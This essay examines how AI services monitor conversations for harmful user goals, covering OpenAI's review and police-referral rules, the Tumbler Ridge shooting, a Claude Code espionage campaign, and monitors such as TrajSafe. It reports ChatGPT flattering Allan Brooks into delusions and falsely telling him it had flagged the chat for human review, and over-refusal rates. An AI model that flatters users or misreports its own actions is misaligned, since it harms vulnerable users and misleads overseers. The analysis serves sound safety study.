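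OpenAI's published procedure focuses on the account. Automated systems flag activity, then trained people read it in context because, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the systems may detect a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. After a serious violation, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.

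OpenAI's response depends on who is in danger. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI explained in 2025 that it may contact the police if someone appears to threaten others and reviewers find the threat imminent. It doesn't automatically refer users who are at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Since May 2026, adults have been able to opt in to the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). They nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom the company may notify after automated detection and human review.

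OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates that help the assistant itself recognise danger that emerges over time from subtle or changing cues. The stated purpose is to make its replies safer, which is a different task from deciding whether to ban or report someone.

Retention rules limit what a service can learn by linking conversations and accounts. OpenAI's general rule in 2025 was to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Suppose a service could read only the last 30 days of chats, and the four phone questions came three weeks apart. At the fourth question, it would still have the third but not the first two, and its estimate would reach 36% instead of 67%.

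A service can keep a conversation's safety score longer than its text. Anthropic's 2025 rules for consumer accounts allowed it to store flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. After two years, a reviewer might see that a conversation had been scored as dangerous but have no way to check whether the score was wrong.

### The privacy cost

Most people whose records a service links have done nothing wrong. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If a service kept 30 suspicious-looking requests for each of 200 million people, it would hold six billion requests. Many would concern illness, sex, violence at home or thoughts of suicide. Because harm is so rare, nearly all of the requests would come from harmless users. A leak or an overbroad government demand would expose what those users would least like others to read.

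Services also have this evidence partly because users expect privacy. Elliot Taylor runs ThroughLine, a company that directs chatbot users to crisis services. He said in a Reuters report carried by The Standard that people in distress tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell a person. He warned that governments could add to the danger by pressing companies to cut these users off, because someone whose conversation ends may be left without support and nobody would know. The same report cites New York University research in which stricter moderation drove sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated platforms. Ending or deterring these conversations leaves services with less evidence about the people they are trying to monitor.

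Keeping one more month of everyone's history has drawbacks for every user, but it helps detect only those whose earlier messages add something the recent ones lack. A service that stores history only after a flag avoids most of these drawbacks, but it loses the harmless-looking early messages that would have made sense later.

Law and company policy also allow a service to disclose much more than they require it to. Under a policy from OpenAI (2026), the company answers a government's request for user data only if the request has valid legal force, or if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The policy covers government requests but doesn't settle when the company should go to the police unasked, which is the central question in the next case.

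### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the account without telling the police |
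| 10 February 2026 | The attacker kills eight people |
| Later in February | OpenAI finds her second account and announces changes to its referral rules |
| April | OpenAI's chief executive apologises, and families sue in a U.S. federal court |
| September | British Columbia sues, and OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the families' suits |
| 18 November | OpenAI files arguments for dismissing 41 suits |
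| 3 December | A judge refuses to keep most of the chat material secret |

The fullest official description is a 26 February letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the user's account, and people then reviewed it and decided that she had broken OpenAI's rules. They also considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI required "credible and imminent planning" for that, which it says it did not identify from what it could see at the time.

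The plaintiffs give a different account of the second decision. They allege that the automated flag was for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has denied some of the related claims, telling NPR that an executive named in the suits had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). No court has yet tested either side's claims at trial.

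In either version of events, the monitor worked in June 2025, since it flagged the account from among those of hundreds of millions of users. The dispute is about the threshold for the next step. The attack came about eight months after the review, so even a reviewer who had judged the user's goal correctly might not have found the imminent danger that the threshold required. The user might also have formed the plan after the review. A threshold based on how soon someone will act can miss a danger that one based on the person's goal would catch, but a goal-based threshold would also send the police to many people who have violent fantasies and no plan.

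Much of what is now known about the attacker was not available to the reviewers in June. OpenAI had a system to find banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after the authorities had released her name. Until then, the service treated the two accounts as belonging to different people, so what the reviewers had learned gave it no reason to be more suspicious of her later messages.

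Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers have since said her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Neither fact is strong evidence of a harmless goal. A user may write less because she has lost interest, or because she has stopped planning and started preparing. If one in five people who planned an attack would name the target to a chatbot, and nobody else would, never naming it has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which hardly lowers the probability that the user is planning an attack.

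Hindsight also distorts the picture in the other direction. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the magazine Mother Jones has published conversations about guns from the months before the attack, and that British Columbia's attorney general called them "deeply disturbing". Readers of these extracts know that the attack followed, and journalists chose them from thousands of messages. To judge the June decision fairly, we would need to know how many accounts with similar conversations belonged to people who never attacked anyone.

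OpenAI has nevertheless changed its rule. O'Leary writes that its criteria now allow for a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat, and that mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June to the police. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. The letter gives no estimate of how many more harmless users OpenAI will refer as a result.

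When a service changes its criteria, stored history helps only if someone reviews it again. The letter dates some of the changes to "several months" before it was written, which would place them before the attack. OpenAI told the police about the account only after the attack, so it apparently didn't apply the revised criteria to cases it had already closed.

British Columbia argues that privacy did not prevent OpenAI from warning authorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province says OpenAI already had the user's name, email and network addresses for both accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to do so. The complaint also criticizes OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which it says instructed ChatGPT to assume the best intentions without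 asking users to clarify them.

In its November filing, OpenAI replied that it had no duty to warn. California law requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but the company argued that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also invoked constitutional free speech protections.

The attacker's chat history is becoming public. OpenAI wanted to keep the chats sealed, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and a U.S. law on stored communications. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge rejected all three arguments and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of practical advice on weapons. She noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The province and the school district say the full record contains more than 29,000 messages.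 Few users who confide in a chatbot are likely to expect that a court could release so much of what they wrote.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The model received technical tasks but not the purpose that connected them. Brown and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of misuse in which each request looks harmless on its own.

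Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and that it eventually uncovered the operation because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. The first alarm covered only part of the activity, and investigators found the rest by following connections between records that a monitor checking one request at a time would have missed.

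Anthropic learned from the investigation who was behind the campaign and how many targets it had, so this evidence wasn't available at the first alarm. The attackers had already succeeded against a few targets by then. Anthropic is also the only source for the detection itself, and catching this campaign doesn't show how many others it missed.

### Allan Brooks and a goal with two authors

Both cases so far concerned what the user wanted. In May 2025, a Canadian named Allan Brooks came to want things he might never have wanted without the chatbot. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to study the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks over nearly a month that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the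 world was in his hands. It encouraged him to build fantastical devices, including a tractor beam, and urged him to report his discoveries to the U.S. National Security Agency and other government bodies.

A monitor that read only Brooks's messages would see him adopt one grandiose aim after another. It might conclude that he had hidden these aims at first, or that his goal had drifted by itself. The chatbot's replies suggest instead that he and the chatbot produced the drift together. Each reply made the next step seem more reasonable, and his next message gave the chatbot something larger to agree with.

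The dialogue models described earlier allow for this, because the chance of a goal change can depend on the system's last action. Even a small effect per turn adds up in a long exchange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 0.2% chance per turn of adopting a delusional aim when the replies are neutral, and a 2% chance when they are flattering. After 100 turns, the chance that he has adopted it is 18% with neutral replies and 87% with flattering ones.

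Some of the evidence was easy to detect, at least afterwards. In a later analysis, Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to Brooks, though this doesn't show that any alarm reached a person in May. In September 2025, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* reported that OpenAI had admitted its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

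The best evidence came from Brooks himself. Once he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot claimed that it had escalated the conversation and flagged it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this, or see whether the conversation had been flagged automatically. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. He tried twice more without reaching anyone who could act on his report. A service that links its records can still fail to connect a conversation with a complaint about it.

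One transcript can't establish how much the replies contributed, because nobody knows what Brooks would have come to believe with a more sceptical chatbot. A company can estimate the effect across many people by randomly giving comparable users one of two versions of a model. If more of those with the first version develop such aims, the difference is due to the model. The company would have to follow the same users over weeks of conversations and keep their linked histories, which reduces their privacy.

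The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge raise the same possibility. British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent ideas, and the judge called ChatGPT's responses to the attacker a central issue. If the allegation is true, the account OpenAI banned in June 2025 contained evidence about ChatGPT as well as about the user.

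## When should a system ask, verify or judge only its answer?

A belief about a user's goal doesn't settle how a system should respond to her, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let *C* be the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless user, and *H* the cost of wrongly helping a harmful one. If the probability of a harmful goal is *b*, helping has an expected cost of *b* × *H* and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *b*) × *C*. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

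*b* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The four questions about location sharing brought the belief to 0.67, so the system should intervene. When the monitor couldn't read the third question, the belief reached only 0.43, so the system should answer.

The threshold falls as *H* grows relative to *C*.

| Costs | Threshold | Belief of 0.67 | Belief of 0.43 |
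|---|---|---|---|
| *C* is three times *H* | 0.75 | Answer | Answer |
| *C* and *H* are equal | 0.50 | Intervene | Answer |
| *H* is three times *C* | 0.25 | Intervene | Intervene |
| *H* is 99 times *C* | 0.01 | Intervene | Intervene |

In the last row, the system would stop nearly everyone, because the belief is already 3% after someone asks how location sharing works, a question that is no evidence of harm.

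*H* and *C* are both hard to estimate. *H* should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small if the phone's manual contains the same information. *C* includes the chance that a frightened user never finds out that her partner is tracking her. Both also depend on the action. Banning an account hurts a harmless user more than withholding one answer does, so it should require a stronger belief that the user is harmful, and a police referral should require a stronger belief still.

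The rule above allows only two actions, but a system can also ask the user a question, request proof, or give an answer that is acceptable whoever she is.

### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

A question can improve the decision only if some reply would change it. Suppose the assistant asks whose phone it is, and 80% of harmless users but only 8% of harmful users say it is their own. With these invented numbers, that reply lowers the assistant's belief that the user is harmful from 0.43 to 0.07, and any other reply raises it to 0.77. If harmful users say the phone is theirs as often as harmless users do, the reply is no longer evidence, as with the cover stories described earlier.

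Economists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in. For example, a sender who knows that the value is 37 might reveal only that it is between 20 and 60.

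How much a message can reveal depends on whether the sender and receiver want the same thing. In the extreme cases described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but the messages are no more informative than babbling if their interests are directly opposed.

The model doesn't fit the phone example exactly, because the hidden fact in that example is a person's purpose, not a number on a scale. But the reason for distrust still applies. The tracker and the frightened user both want the assistant to answer, and either can type "it's my own phone" without effort or penalty. If that sentence is enough to get an answer, both have a reason to write it.

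Real users are less calculating than the people in such models, and many won't have considered that a monitor is reading. Their explanations are therefore some evidence of their goals, but that evidence weakens as users learn which explanations work.

A question can also help an honest user get a better answer, and some people will openly say that the phone belongs to a partner. The assistant can make a lie less useful too. If the user says the phone is hers, the assistant can explain how to check its settings and turn sharing off, which doesn't help someone who wants to follow another person.

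### TrajSafe, a monitor that can ask

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, present a monitor called TrajSafe that can do more than flag or block. It reads each user message before the assistant answers and can give the assistant an instruction. Its actions fall into five groups:

- engage, which means letting the assistant answer normally (a "pass") or adding a safety note,
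- probe, by asking what the request means, whether the user has permission, or where the conversation is heading,
- shape the answer, for example by keeping it general or leaving part of it out,
- divert the user towards a safer goal or a specialist, and
- refuse.

The monitor is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues first trained it to use these actions on simulated conversations, from 50 harmful and 50 harmless scenarios. They then applied reinforcement learning to 250 more of each kind. At every turn, the monitor tried two instructions and the conversation continued separately from each, so that training could compare the results. The monitor never saw whether the user's goal was harmful, but its reward depended on it:

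reward = ½ × (1 − *h*) + ½ × *s*

Here *h* is the harmfulness of the finished conversation, rated from 0 to 1 by a separate model, and *s* scores how often the monitor intervened. In a harmful conversation, *s* is 0 if the monitor never intervened, 1 if it intervened once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each intervention after the second. In a harmless conversation, *s* is 1 if the monitor never intervened and at most 0.3 if it did.

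This reward implies a probability of harm above which the system should intervene. One needless intervention in a harmless five-turn conversation lowers *s* from 1 to 0.24, which lowers the reward by 0.38. Ignoring a fully harmful conversation lowers the reward from 1 to 0. If a single intervention would have prevented the harm, the threshold is 0.38 / (0.38 + 1), or about 0.28. The score *s* is also the same for every kind of intervention, so a clarifying question to a frightened user is penalized as much as a flat refusal.

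Guo and colleagues tested the monitor on 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios that were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations in which the assistant gave a harmful answer and the percentage of harmless ones in which it refused unnecessarily.

| Assistant | Harmful answers, alone | Harmful answers, with TrajSafe | Needless refusals, alone | Needless refusals, with TrajSafe |
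|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 15.1 |

The guard model that prevented the most harm still left harmful answers in 6% to 30% of harmful conversations, and assistants using it needlessly refused 53% to 62% of harmless users. TrajSafe intervened on only about 5% of turns in harmless conversations.

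The results are strong, but language models played all the users. As in the test of *DeepContext*, the harmful and harmless scenarios also came from different collections. The training scenarios came from these same collections, so the monitor may have learned partly to recognise which collection a scenario came from.

The study doesn't show whether asking helps. TrajSafe often probed or diverted when it intervened in harmful conversations, but Guo and colleagues report no turn at which a question changed the outcome, and they didn't test the monitor without its questions. The monitor never asks a question in their worked example, in which a parent wants to hide a monitoring app on a son's phone. It has the assistant refuse and suggest alternatives at the first turn, and it intervenes again at the third, when the parent asks how to intercept the son's messages without his consent. It lets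 the assistant answer at the other three turns, when the parent asks about legitimate parental controls, apps that the son would know of and agree to, and how to discuss online safety with him.

### What a credential adds

A system can rely more on a claim if it can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme. The other extreme is claims that the receiver can verify, where the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Most real evidence falls between the two.

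As an invented example, suppose 30% of harmless users and 1% of harmful ones hold some credential, and everyone who holds it shows it. Showing the credential has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.30, or 1/30, and lowers the belief from 0.43 to about 0.02. Lacking it has a ratio of 0.99/0.70, or 1.4, and raises the belief only to about 0.51. Lacking the credential is weak evidence of harm because most harmless users don't have it either.

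If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, however, even this small rise takes the belief over the threshold. Of 1,000 users with a belief of 0.43, about 427 are harmful. Without the check, the system answers everyone and makes 427 mistakes. With the check, it answers 172 harmless users and 4 harmful ones, and stops everyone else. Mistakes fall only from 427 to 405, and 401 of them now affect harmless users without a credential.

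The same check helps more when the system would otherwise have refused. Of 1,000 users who each have a 0.67 probability of being harmful, about 330 are harmless, and without a check the system would refuse all 330. With the check, it answers 99 of the harmless users and 7 harmful ones, so the number of mistakes falls from 330 to 238.

### Trusted access and who is left out

AI companies mostly use credentials in this second way, to relax restrictions that apply to everyone else. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme's current form, Daybreak, launched in May and gained two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic runs a similar Cyber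 Verification Program with three tiers. For biology, OpenAI invites organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and its *Request access* covers a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals for defensive security work | Individuals and organisations |
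| Daybreak Red | Specialised models, and fewer refusals for authorised attack testing | Organisations |
| Cyber Verification Program | Advanced security work with fewer interruptions | Organisations for all three tiers, depending on their plan, and individuals for one |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | General models for legitimate biology | Organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind | A specialised life-science model | Eligible institutions |

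According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. The key makes it harder for someone to steal an account and use the owner's access.

These conditions exclude many harmless people. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. At Anthropic, independent researchers, software maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for the "Defense" tier. Anthropic's earlier form, *Cyber Use Case*, also excluded organisations whose agreements prevented the company from keeping their data. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special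 Access Program* to selected institutions with service agreements, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Students and scientists without an institution may have no way to prove that their work is legitimate.

An identity check alone is also hardly evidence of a user's goal, because the tracker and the frightened user may both have valid passports. Identification works partly by giving people more to lose if they lie. It is stronger evidence when an employer also confirms what work the person does.

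Even then, the credential describes the person at the time of approval, and her goal may change later. OpenAI therefore keeps some safeguards for approved users, and its systems may still refuse requests that seem offensive, abusive or too ambiguous. The credential lowers the initial probability that the user has a harmful goal, but the system still has to judge her requests.

None of these programmes covers the phone example. A frightened user is unlikely to have a relevant credential, and she may not want to hand over her passport to ask who can see her location.

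### An answer that is acceptable for either user

Sometimes a system doesn't have to decide which of the two users it is talking to. In the phone example, it could explain how to check who can see one's own location and how to remove them, but not how to hide location sharing on somebody else's phone. This would give the frightened user most of what she needs while giving the tracker little help.

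The table compares this limited answer with the alternatives, using invented costs.

| Response | Cost if the user is harmful | Cost if the user is harmless | Expected cost at 0.43 | Expected cost at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100 | 0 | 43 | 67 |
| Limited answer | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 57 | 33 |

With these values, the limited answer is best for any belief between 19% and 84%. In the earlier example of a deleted message, the belief could reasonably be anywhere from 24% to 67%, depending on why the message was missing. That whole range falls within the limits, so the system doesn't need to find out why the message was missing.

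OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company moved away from training its models simply to comply or refuse. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting a compound used in fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information. It responded to the intent implied by the wording, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

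The new training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is now the response's helpfulness and *s* is its safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer scores 0 because *s* is 0. A bare refusal scores close to 0 because it hardly helps. A general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.6, which is more than a fuller answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's underlying aim.

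OpenAI also changed its definition of an unsafe answer about wrongdoing. The definition used to depend on whether the request sought instructions or advice for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not practical guidance.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer than the one trained to refuse on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests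 about illicit behaviour. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts and judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

When the models did fail, their failures were milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, and a language model did most of the grading. However, the human reviewers, working without OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions.

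Later work has tried to combine useful answers with a firm refusal boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. It contrasts this with SafeSteer (2025), which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes to move the response towards safe content. TrajSafe's shaping actions have a similar aim but work from outside the model, through instructions.

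### When harm builds up across answers

The main objection to judging only the answer is that its harm can depend on earlier messages. Guo and colleagues gave three assistants the same harmful goals, either in a single message or over several turns. The share of cases with a harmful answer rose from 10% with a single message to 86% over several turns for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1% to 42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini. A longer conversation has more answers that could be harmful, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, good results on single messages don't guarantee safe conversations. Yuan and colleagues graded each response separately.

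The harm also depends on what the user does with the answer. An explanation of how to find hidden location sharing protects someone who checks her own phone, but it could also show someone tracking another person what to avoid.

Limiting detail still limits the damage, whatever the user's goal, but how much depends on the kind of limit. If each answer may provide up to 15% of what a harmful user needs, seven answers could provide all of it. Leaving the same essential detail out of every answer is a stronger limit, because no number of answers will supply that detail if the user can't work it out from the rest. This holds even if she spreads her questions over several accounts that the service can't link.

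A service can't always find such a detail, because a harmless user may need the same information that makes an answer dangerous. It then has to consider what it has already disclosed. TurnGate does this by judging whether the next answer, combined with earlier ones, would be enough to carry out the harm.

Some harms have little to do with how detailed a reply is. ChatGPT's replies to Allan Brooks were harmful because they confirmed his delusions, and vaguer praise might have done the same. A system would have to judge how its replies affect the person over time, which again requires reading the conversation.

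OpenAI's policy still considers intent when it is clear. If a user says she wants to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information it would give to others. In the phone example, the user says in the fifth message that she wants to follow her partner's movements. That could justify withholding an answer that was acceptable one message earlier.
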